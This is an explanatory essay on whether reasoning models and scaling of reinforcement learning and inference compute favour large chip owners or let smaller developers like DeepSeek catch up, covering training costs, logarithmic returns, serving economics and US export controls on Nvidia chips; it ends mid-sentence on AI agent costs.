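# Do reasoning models widen or narrow the advantage of owning more compute?

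## Reasoning models and what a compute advantage is

A reasoning model is a language model trained through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched or came close to o1 on tests of science, mathematics and programming, according to the policy analyst Dean Ball's *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025). R1 was also an open-weight model, so anyone could download its parameters and run it on their own or rented chips.

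Reasoning models changed how developers use compute. Compute is the amount of calculation that AI chips perform, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or chip-hours. Some people expect the change to favour the companies and countries that own the most chips, while others expect it to let smaller ones catch up. The answer depends on where the compute goes and on what "advantage" means, which people on both sides often leave unstated.

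### Where the compute goes

A language model's training starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. A token is a unit of text, about a short word, and developers measure and price a model's output in tokens. For years, developers improved models mostly by doing more pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training, according to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025).

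Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as competition mathematics or programming exercises, and training reinforces whatever the model wrote on the way to a correct answer. According to a primer by the research organisation Epoch AI, R1's training graded only the final answer, not the steps before it. Developers could already prompt models such as GPT-4 to reason step by step, but the benefit of longer chains of thought ran out quickly. After RL training, models write long chains in which they try an approach, find an error and start again, and their accuracy keeps rising as the chains lengthen.

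Running a model to produce output is called inference. Every token of a chain of thought takes calculation, so an answer thirty times longer uses roughly thirty times as much chip time. Developers use inference at deployment to serve users, and inference during training to produce data or feedback for the training itself. RL uses a great deal of inference during training because the model has to write out every attempt. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes RL runs at the Chinese company ByteDance in which each training step needed 32 attempts at each of 16 problems. Once the attempts averaged 100,000 tokens, one step took about four hours on 256 of Nvidia's A100 chips.

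A developer pays for training once, however many customers the model later has, but pays for inference every time the model is used. Ord estimates that RL raised the total training cost of the first reasoning models by about 1%, whereas their headline results needed around 30 times as much inference.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimate that reasoning training probably adds less than 20% to the training cost. They also fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores, and used it to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On a set of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. That figure is rough, since the same method gave anything from 1 to 100 times for Anthropic's models. It also includes gains that come partly from longer answers rather than from training alone. Anthropic's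 Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking switched on, which adds to the cost of each use.

### The o1 chart

Much of the debate goes back to a two-panel chart in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1. Both panels show o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, with one attempt per question. GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems, and the finished o1 averaged 74%. The left panel plots o1's accuracy against the compute OpenAI used for RL training, and the right panel plots it against the compute the model used while answering. In both, accuracy rises in a nearly straight line.

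The horizontal axes are easy to misread because they are logarithmic and OpenAI left the numbers off. Each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. Ord worked out that each axis spans almost exactly a factor of 100, and a later version of the chart, which shows relative amounts of compute, confirms this. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 20% to about 80% with more inference, and from about 33% to about 66% with more RL training. A tenfold increase in inference therefore added about 30 percentage points, while a tenfold increase in RL training added a little over 16.

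This result comes from one model on one exam, but the general pattern also appeared elsewhere. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3, which was trained with much more compute than its predecessor o1, raised the rating on the contest site Codeforces from 1673 to 2724. Ord finds that scores rise from 20% to 80% with a hundredfold increase in inference compute on several other combinations of model and test, but notes that some level off early or rise more slowly.

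In ByteDance's runs, the model's answers grew longer as RL training went on, and accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of their average length. OpenAI's announcement gives no answer lengths for the left panel, but if o1 behaved the same way, part of the panel's apparent gain from training came from thinking for longer.

### Logarithmic returns

Compute has logarithmic returns when multiplying it by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the result. For the right-hand panel, on the straight part of the line, one can write

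accuracy = starting accuracy + 30 × log₁₀(compute ÷ starting compute)

with accuracy in percentage points. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds 30 points. The next 30 points take the total from 10 units to 100, so they cost ten times as much as the ones before. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by Ord, makes the point that a straight line on such a chart looks like healthy progress but means that costs grow exponentially for steady gains. Simply running an ordinary model many times and keeping the best answer produces much the same line.

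Training follows a similar rule. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, illustrated it with made-up numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025): a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

Suppose two labs run equally good models on the same test, but the larger lab has more chips and can run ten times as much inference per question.

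| | Larger lab | Smaller lab | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 units: 50% | 1 unit: 20% | 30 points |
| Both spend ten times more | 100 units: 80% | 10 units: 50% | 30 points |
| Both spend ten times more again | 1,000 units: at most 100% | 100 units: 80% | at most 20 points |

Between the first two rows, the larger lab's extra compute grows from 9 units to 90, but its lead stays the same because the lead depends on the ratio between the labs' compute. To increase its lead, the larger lab has to grow its compute by a larger factor than its rival does. The lead shrinks only in the last row, where the larger lab runs out of questions to get right.

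Real tests have such ceilings, but the compute needed to reach them varies widely. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of compute up to a point, then flattened. On two of the easier mathematics tests, that point came below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question, whereas scores on the 2025 AIME were still climbing steeply. Two labs can therefore get similar scores on an old test but very different scores on a harder one.

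### Four gaps

A compute advantage is what a developer or country gains over its rivals by having more chips. There are at least four ways to measure it, and the advantage can grow by one measure while shrinking by another.

The lead in the table above concerns the best result anyone can reach, regardless of cost. In late 2024 a version of o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find simple. The first estimate put the cost at about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $3 for an untrained person. Ord noted in April 2025 that the estimate for a cheaper setting of o3 had since risen tenfold, so $3,000 was probably too low. Those costs ruled out commercial use, but only someone with a lot of chips could produce the result at all.

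The capability lag is the time a follower takes to match a result the leader has reached. It was about four months, measured from o1's announcement to R1's release.

A compute advantage also includes the volume of work that a developer or country can serve. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argued in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that China would probably match American models that year, but that this mattered less than people thought. He compared AI systems to remote employees and said that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, could put ten times as many of them to work. The commentary's chart shows the United States with 77% of compute and China with 12%, which is closer to six times. Longer thinking reduces the volume of work that the same chips can serve. If a model takes ten seconds over a reply that used to take one, Heim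 said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, nobody else can use those chips in the meantime.

The price of access is what users pay for a given quality of answer. It separates rich users from poor ones, as well as one developer from another. By Ball's figures, o1 cost 27 times as much to use as R1. Yet Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) observes that OpenAI was also charging ten times its usual subscription for the version that used the most inference, so for the first time a customer with more money could buy noticeably better answers.

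The ByteDance work shows how one change can narrow the gap in best results between developers while widening the gap in how many problems they can handle. Zhang and colleagues gave an open-weight model with 36 billion parameters, small by the standards of the leading labs, further training on programming problems. They then ran it in 16 parallel threads, each of which wrote a program, checked it and revised it for up to 16 rounds. The system beat GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting on 456 hard contest problems, about eight months after GPT-5 came out. But it used 7.6 million tokens per problem on average, around a hundred times as many as a single attempt, so a given stock of chips could handle only about a hundredth as many problems. A developer with few chips could use this method to match a rival with more chips on a handful of problems, but would fall further behind in volume.

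### Reaching a level and going beyond it

The gaps also change in different ways as AI gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown explained why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), a year before o1. They focus on training and combine two trends. Better chips deliver more calculation per dollar, and better algorithms deliver more performance per calculation. Between 2017 and 2021, for instance, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 to $5.

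Pilz and colleagues distinguish two simultaneous effects of such a fall. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys more performance, so the largest investors can reach higher performance. A new capability therefore appears first at the largest investors, then at mid-sized companies and eventually among individuals. By then, the largest investors have more advanced capabilities.

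The same logic applies to the two invented labs. If a better algorithm makes every unit of compute ten times as effective for both, the smaller lab rises from 20% to 50% and the larger lab from 50% to 80%. The smaller lab appears to catch up if we look only at who has reached 50%, but the gap between the labs is still 30 percentage points.

Faster progress shortens the follower's lag but doesn't change the leader's lead in points. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year and the leader has R times the follower's compute, the follower needs log R ÷ log g years to match the leader's earlier result unaided. In early 2025 Ord estimated the combined improvement from algorithms and chips at about fourfold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute lags by about 20 months. If the improvement were tenfold a year, the lag would be 12 months.

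This simple picture assumes that everyone spends a constant amount and gets the same improvements. Pilz and colleagues then relax both assumptions, which mostly favors the leaders. The largest investors have raised their spending faster than others, and they increasingly keep their algorithms secret. In contests such as securities trading or litigation, a small edge in performance can bring most of the winnings. But performance ceilings let followers narrow the gap, and releasing a model's parameters spares everyone else the cost of training it.

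When R1 came out, commentators drew opposite conclusions from it. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) took R1's reportedly low cost as evidence that clever engineering could substitute for massive computing power. Ball argued that chips would matter more, because serving reasoning models to millions of people takes many chips. Amodei thought that cheap RL training was temporary.

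## Whether reasoning training stays cheap enough for smaller developers

A smaller developer can make a competitive reasoning model only if it can afford the RL training. R1 made that training look affordable. Whether it stays affordable depends on how much RL the best models need and how much additional RL improves them.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained V3-Base, a model that had only been pre-trained, to reason. In each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, with a chain of thought in every answer. A program then graded the 512 answers. For mathematics, it compared the final answer with the known solution, and for programming, it ran the code against prepared tests. It also gave credit for putting the reasoning between the required markers.

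The training algorithm then compared each answer with the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns one point. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. RL therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and a weak base model solves few hard problems.

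DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, generating about 5.3 million answers. The resulting model, R1-Zero, had seen no worked examples of reasoning after pre-training. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer throughout training. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and first fine-tuned it (trained it further on example answers) with a few thousand readable chains of thought. After a round of RL, the model wrote many answers to a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, fine-tuned V3-Base on all of these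 examples, and finished with a second, shorter round of RL.

### What the $294,000 covers

In September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper, DeepSeek disclosed for the first time that this training cost US$294,000, according to the CTV News article *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The figure assumes that each Nvidia H800 chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chips × hours | Chip-hours | Cost |
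|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making the fine-tuning data | | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 × 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek writes the number of chips as "64*8", which is 512. Running 512 chips for 198 hours takes about 101,000 chip-hours, which fits DeepSeek's total. Some reports, including HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover*, misread "64*8" as 648, but that many chips would take about 128,000 chip-hours, which doesn't fit the total.

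V3's final training run took 2.788 million H800 hours, or about $5.6 million at the same rental rate, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Turning V3-Base into R1 therefore cost about 5% as much as training V3. Before the disclosure, Epoch AI had estimated that R1's RL training cost about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of V3's pre-training.

Both of DeepSeek's figures cover only the cost of successful runs, not the work that led to them. For example, DeepSeek tried R1's recipe on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, using A100 chips that are not in the table. Bank of America called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omitted research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion. R1's training used about 1% as many chips.

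Research on RL can easily cost more than the final training run. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 chip-hours to compare RL training methods, nearly three times R1's total and on newer chips. So $294,000 is roughly what R1 would cost a developer who already had V3-Base and knew the training recipe, which cost more than that to invent.

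### Amodei's crossover point

Amodei argued in January 2025 that R1 came at a "crossover point". He said RL for reasoning was new and every company was still spending very little on it, so raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. DeepSeek's $294,000 falls within that range. If returns are logarithmic, going from $100 million to $1 billion brings the same gain as going from $100,000 to $1 million. Many companies could afford the extra $900,000 for the smaller increase, but the larger one costs an extra $900 million.

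Companies were already working to raise their RL spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. Amodei concluded that several could make good reasoning models at the time, but that this would "rapidly cease to be true". RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) added that companies with hundreds of thousands of chips could apply DeepSeek's discoveries to train more powerful models.

This argument is about whether small developers can keep up with the best models. A small developer could keep making models comparable to R1 more and more cheaply while still falling further behind the leaders.

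Amodei also attached the condition that a company start from a strong pre-trained model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They gave a 14-billion-parameter base model RL training on mathematics, then compared how it tackled 240 questions before and after. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Only 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the base model had not used in its own 16 attempts, and the base model might have used some of those too if given more attempts.

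In this experiment, RL mostly changed how often the model chose strategies it already had, but it sometimes did more. On one task where the base model rarely succeeded, RL raised the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The run was also short, at 200 steps compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. Still, if RL works mainly by drawing out abilities the model gained in pre-training, cheap RL is of limited use to a developer that can neither afford to train a good base model nor get one from someone else.

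### How fast RL spending grew

In May 2025 Epoch AI tried to estimate how long reasoning training would stay cheap. OpenAI had used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and released o3 four months after o1. Epoch forecast that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would match the compute used in the largest training runs within about a year.

Epoch estimated that R1's RL took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and that the largest training runs took over 10²⁶, a gap of about 170-fold. Growth at that pace would close the gap in seven to eleven months. DeepSeek's own cost figure is less than a third of Epoch's, but starting that much lower would add only about two months.

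Until RL reaches that size, a developer can increase it quickly by moving a small share of its existing chips from other work. After that, RL can grow only as fast as the developer's total training compute, which Epoch estimated was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch also warned that developers might run out of suitable problems first, or find that skills learned on mathematics and code did not carry over to work that is harder to check.

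When Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute for RL as for pre-training, according to Ord in *How Well Does RL Scale?*. Ord, writing that October, thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this point but were probably close.

Some good reasoning models needed very little RL. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1, and its RL training used less than 1% of the compute used to train its base model. But Nvidia had first trained it on reasoning generated by R1, so the figure is low partly because DeepSeek had already used compute to train R1.

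### Why RL needs the square of the increase

On the o1 chart, as Ord read it, a tenfold increase added about 30 points through inference but only about half as many through RL training. Suppose one developer multiplies its inference by N and another multiplies its RL by M. They gain equally when

15 × log₁₀ M = 30 × log₁₀ N, which means M = N²

A developer needs about ten times more RL compute to match the gain from a threefold increase in inference compute, and 10,000 times more to match a hundredfold increase.

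Ord checked this against OpenAI's later models. In a chart from the o3 launch, accuracy on another version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold, or nearly 16 points for each tenfold increase. To match o3, o1 needed about three times as many tokens, which is what the rule predicts for a model trained with a tenth as much RL compute.

By the same reasoning, RL compares even worse with pre-training. Earlier estimates suggested that a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, about one GPT generation, improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Under Ord's rule, getting the same improvement from RL would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

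Developers went ahead anyway because RL started from a small base. If pre-training costs 1 unit and RL costs r units, increasing RL tenfold multiplies the total cost by (1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r).

| RL as a share of pre-training | Total before | Total after tenfold more RL | Total cost multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

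Each row shows the same improvement in accuracy, but achieving it adds 9% to the cost of training in the first row and multiplies that cost by five and a half in the third. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had scaled up RL about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. He expected that they might be able to afford one more tenfold increase, after which scaling RL would no longer be cheap.

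Ord attributes the poor returns to how little information RL extracts from the text the model writes. In pre-training, the model gets a correction at every token, because the actual next token is known. In RL with a pass-or-fail check, it gets at most one bit for an entire chain of thought. For a chain of 10,000 tokens, that is at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token, and longer tasks lower the figure further. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimated that RL yields 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training.

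Counting bits ignores how useful each one is. A correction in pre-training may only affect the choice between two synonyms, while the bit from RL indicates whether the model's whole approach worked. Ord himself points out that RL has taken AI systems past human level, which imitating human text has not done. RL's low information rate makes its poor returns unsurprising, but it doesn't establish how poor they are.

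### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that when a model can already solve a task with more thinking, adding inference often works better than adding RL. But it doubts his 10,000-fold figure, because he read the slopes from a handful of points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axes.

The result is very sensitive to those slopes. Ord's own readings of 60 and 33 points give a ratio of 1.8 instead of 2. With a ratio of 1.8, a hundredfold increase in inference corresponds to about 4,000 times more RL, less than half of Ord's figure.

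Epoch's more important objection is that better methods can change the slope. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL when it trained o1 and o3, because RL was a small part of the cost. Epoch cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which their recipe, ScaleRL, improved with compute more than twice as fast as the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. If OpenAI could double the slope in its own RL panel, RL would return as much as inference and the squaring would disappear. Epoch concedes that these experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they show only that the slope can change.

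Khatri and colleagues also found that the line eventually bends. They fitted their results with an S-shaped curve:

share of the possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The ceiling depends on the recipe. For example, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling on held-out mathematics problems from 52% to 61%. Some recipes that looked better in small runs had lower ceilings, so a developer that compares results only at small scale can pick the wrong one.

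A developer can reduce that risk by fitting the curve early. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. But that only doubled the compute, and Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of such predictions varied with the training problems and the subject tested. Neither study gives much support for extrapolating by a factor of a million, as Ord does when comparing RL with a GPT generation.

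### What DeepSeek did next

Developers rarely publish how much of their compute goes to RL. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) that its RL budget exceeded 10% of the cost of pre-training. The share for R1 was about 5.5%. Ten percent of the cost of V3's original pre-training would be a little over $500,000. DeepSeek gave only a lower bound, so the true increase may be larger, but a doubling in eleven months would be far slower than OpenAI's tenfold increase in four months.

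DeepSeek did not think this was enough. It wrote that the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening, and listed too little compute after pre-training as one of three causes. It also reported that V3.2 kept improving as the RL budget grew, and expected more compute to improve it further. This fits Amodei's account, in which developers with fewer chips fall behind once RL becomes expensive.

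The base model also took more compute to train. DeepSeek trained the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens, with 49 billion parameters active per token, compared with 14.8 trillion and 37 billion for V3. Multiplying tokens by active parameters gives about three times V3's pre-training compute, so RL would also need about three times as much if it stayed at the same share of pre-training compute. DeepSeek then used RL to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, and combined more than ten of them into one model.

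Part of the work also went into making practice problems for the models. For V3.2, DeepSeek had an AI agent invent tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget, and write programs to check the solutions. The agent made the tasks gradually harder, and DeepSeek kept only the 4,417 that the model could solve at least once in 100 attempts. If the model made all 100 attempts at each, testing these tasks alone would take over 440,000 attempts, and a developer has to pay for that inference before RL on them begins.

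By September 2026, DeepSeek considered building training tasks more valuable than developing new algorithms. It reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it had used standard methods after pre-training, and that essentially all of the gains came from larger, more varied and more easily checked sets of tasks. Ord's calculation estimates how much more compute improves a model when the training problems stay the same. A developer that finds better problems can improve its model without using more compute for training, though generating those problems on a large scale takes compute too.

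### Who loses from poor returns

If Ord is right about the slope, both smaller developers and the largest owner of chips have to spend far more on RL to reach each new level. A developer with a tenth of the largest owner's RL compute could then make up the difference by letting its model think about three times longer.

A developer that kept its RL spending at R1's $294,000 while the leader spent $294 million would have a thousandth of the leader's RL compute. Under Ord's rule, it could compensate with about 32 times more thinking, provided its base model was as good and longer thinking still helped. It would spend less than the leader on training but more on each answer.

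Expensive RL is worthwhile mainly for companies with many users. Ten times more RL lets a model reach the same accuracy with about a third of the thinking, which cuts inference costs by roughly 68%. When RL costs 1% as much as pre-training, the extra RL pays for itself if the developer expects to spend at least 13% as much on serving the model as on training it. When RL and pre-training cost the same, that threshold rises to 6.6 times the training cost. A company with few customers would do better to skip the extra RL and let its model think longer.

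A ceiling helps the smaller lab more directly. Suppose the larger lab has ten times the smaller lab's RL compute, and both follow the S-shaped curve with B set to 1. When the smaller lab has made 50% of the possible gain, the larger lab has made 91%. If both then increase their RL compute tenfold, they reach 91% and 99%, and the lead falls from 41 points to 8. The larger lab can restore its lead with harder problems, a better base model or a recipe with a higher ceiling, but not by running the old recipe for longer.

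If Epoch is right that better methods have made RL more productive, a smaller developer can reach any given level of performance for less money, but the same proportional advantage in chips gives a larger lab a bigger lead.

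## Whether longer thinking favours those who own more chips

After training, a reasoning model still needs computing power to think each time someone uses it. If most of its improvement over an ordinary model comes from that thinking, a developer short of chips can have an excellent model but be unable to offer it to many people.

### How much of the gain costs extra at every use

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord estimated how much of a reasoning model's improvement over its base model came from longer answers. Using Epoch AI's test results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he plotted the model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through the points. He then measured how far below the line the base model scored at its own, shorter answer length. That gap is the improvement RL produced without lengthening the answers, and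 the rest of the improvement came from longer answers.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice AIME exams) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer thinking took up to 30 times as many tokens on the first test and more than ten times as many on the second.

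Like Ho and Berg, Ord assumed that Anthropic started from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic had improved that model before applying RL, some of the gain at equal length would have come from that improvement, and RL's contribution would be even smaller. Ord's comparison at equal length isolates RL's contribution better than Ho and Berg's method. They split the gain about evenly by switching thinking off, but the model still wrote about twice as much as the base model.

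The percentages cover only one model. They measure how much of the improvement disappears for someone who can't pay for the extra tokens. They don't mean that RL achieved little, because RL taught the model to make use of longer chains.

### Fewer answers from the same chips

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers what happens if pre-trained models stay near the level of GPT-5 and most further improvement comes from longer thinking. The chips that trained a model can then run many copies of it (millions, by Amodei's estimate). If each task takes 100 times more inference than it would with an equally capable model that needed no extra thinking, the developer can handle only 1% as many tasks on the day the model is ready.

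For the same reason, a model's parameters are worth less to anyone who wants to serve millions of people without owning many chips. Someone who steals them, or downloads an open-weight model, avoids the cost of training but still pays for all the inference, which is now most of the total cost. The parameters may be worth more to someone who needs only a few answers, such as a terrorist seeking information about weapons, because longer thinking can make a weaker model capable enough to provide them.

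Longer thinking also lets users with more money buy better answers, especially when someone can check the result or when the task would take a person a long time. A developer can spend 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple question, whereas a larger pre-trained model costs more on every question.

So far this favours whoever owns the most chips, but Ord also sees an effect in the other direction. Selling access to a language model has resembled selling software, where development is expensive and each additional customer adds little cost, so the companies with the most customers benefit most. If two developers each spend $100 million on training, and one sells 10 billion answers while the other sells 100 million, training adds one cent to the cost of each answer for the larger developer and $1 for the smaller. Higher running costs weaken the larger developer's advantage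 because that 99-cent difference becomes a smaller share of the total cost of each answer.

| | Larger developer's cost per answer | Smaller developer's cost per answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, 1 cent of inference each | $0.02 | $1.01 | 50 |
| Thinking 100 times longer, $1 of inference each | $1.01 | $2.00 | 2 |
| The same, but the larger developer pays half as much per token | $0.51 | $2.00 | 4 |

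Ord concludes that the change may "perhaps allow smaller players to compete in the industry". He adds that developers can spread inference over many sites, while a large training run works best with its chips in one place. More companies could then supply the computing power, which would make export controls and the monitoring of large data centres less effective.

Ord became more cautious during 2025. In February he wrote that more inference at deployment would lower the importance of open-weight models and derail rules based on training compute. In October he wrote that it would "somewhat" lower their importance and "potentially undermine" the rules.

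### What a token costs a large operator

In the last row of the table, the smaller developer's disadvantage doubles because the larger one pays less per token. As thinking gets longer, training makes up less of the total cost, so the ratio of the developers' costs approaches the ratio of their prices per token. Large operators probably pay less. A company like Google that designs its own chips avoids Nvidia's profit margin, and a company with many users can batch their requests.

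Batching helps because memory, more than calculation, usually limits how fast a chip generates tokens. Venkat Somala explains the mechanism in *Ban the H20*. For every token, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of the conversation so far. It can read the parameters once for a whole batch of users, but each user needs a separate record. An operator with too few customers to fill a batch therefore does nearly as much reading to serve fewer people. Even with batching, chips typically use only about 10% of their calculating capacity when generating tokens, compared with 30–50% in training.

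Longer thinking makes the records longer, so fewer fit in a chip's memory. Suppose a chip has 50 gigabytes left after storing the parameters. If each record takes half a gigabyte, the chip can serve 100 users at once, but if the chains of thought are ten times longer, it can serve only 10. It then writes about a tenth as many tokens per second, and each answer needs ten times as many, so it finishes only a hundredth as many answers, a much steeper fall than under Ord's proportional rule. Better methods can offset this. By Somala's figures, a technique that DeepSeek developed shrinks the record by over 90%, which would bring the number of users served at once in this example back to 100.

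Long chains of thought make batches smaller, and a batch of 10 is easier to fill than a batch of 100, so having many customers is less of an advantage. A small company may therefore be able to match a large one's cost per answer with far less volume. But long chains of thought also reduce the number of customers each chip can serve.

### Heim on serving users

Heim made a similar argument about China in a late-2024 ChinaTalk interview. A leading model then took about 20,000 chips to train, and he thought a Chinese developer could probably still find that many. He expected a chip shortage to show up first when the developer tried to serve the model, which might reach 1 million users instead of 10 million. Fewer users bring in less money for chips and less data for training, which makes the next model harder to build.

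Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, pointed out in the same conversation that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States. A shortage should have pushed the price up, so either China had enough chips or few people there wanted to use them. Somala's partial explanation is that many Chinese companies bought chips in 2023 to train their own models and then gave up. Their chips sat in small, scattered groups that could run a leading model but were poorly suited to training one.

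Heim's argument therefore depends on demand for chips as well as their scarcity. Reasoning models add to that demand because each user takes up more chip time. Chinese orders for one Nvidia chip jumped after DeepSeek released its models.

### The H20 and the export rules

That chip was the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay within American export limits. It does far less calculation per second than Nvidia's H100, so it is weak for training. But it has 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and its memory bandwidth is 4.0 terabytes per second to the H100's 3.4. The bandwidth is about 18% higher, close to the 20% advantage in peak tokens per second that Somala reports.

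The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China. Somala wanted the United States to ban the chip quickly. A chip one generation old may still deliver 60–70% of the newest generation's inference performance, so H20s sold before a ban would stay useful for years.

He also argued, much less convincingly, that efficiency could cancel out the American lead in hardware. If China had a fifteenth of America's hardware but ran models 30 times more efficiently, it could do twice as much inference. His evidence is the 27-fold gap in price between o1 and R1, but a price includes the seller's profit. DeepSeek also published its model and methods, so American companies could use them on their larger stock of chips.

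The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Brooke Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By 2026 attention had moved to the stronger H200. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that more Chinese buyers had American licences but deliveries were negligible. The first H200s reached China in August under Chinese import licences. Each company's American allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

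Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. According to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), the US Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 that overseas data centres would need licences to provide Chinese companies with significant computing power. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of that firm's research, the rule is dated 19 November and gives operators until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. The United States has thus made it harder for Chinese companies to rent the best inference chips, even though it has made it easier for them to buy some good ones.

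SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may respond by training at home and running inference overseas. The rule targets large blocks of chips, but inference can run on smaller blocks. Ord had described this difficulty for export controls.

### Whether AI agents are getting more expensive

How much work a stock of chips can do also depends on how much inference each task takes. Much of the evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the method. METR uses 228 software tasks, each labelled with the time a professional needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, which is about four minutes for GPT-4.

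Time horizons have grown exponentially, but Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), asked whether developers were paying for this with ever more inference. He defined an agent's hourly cost as

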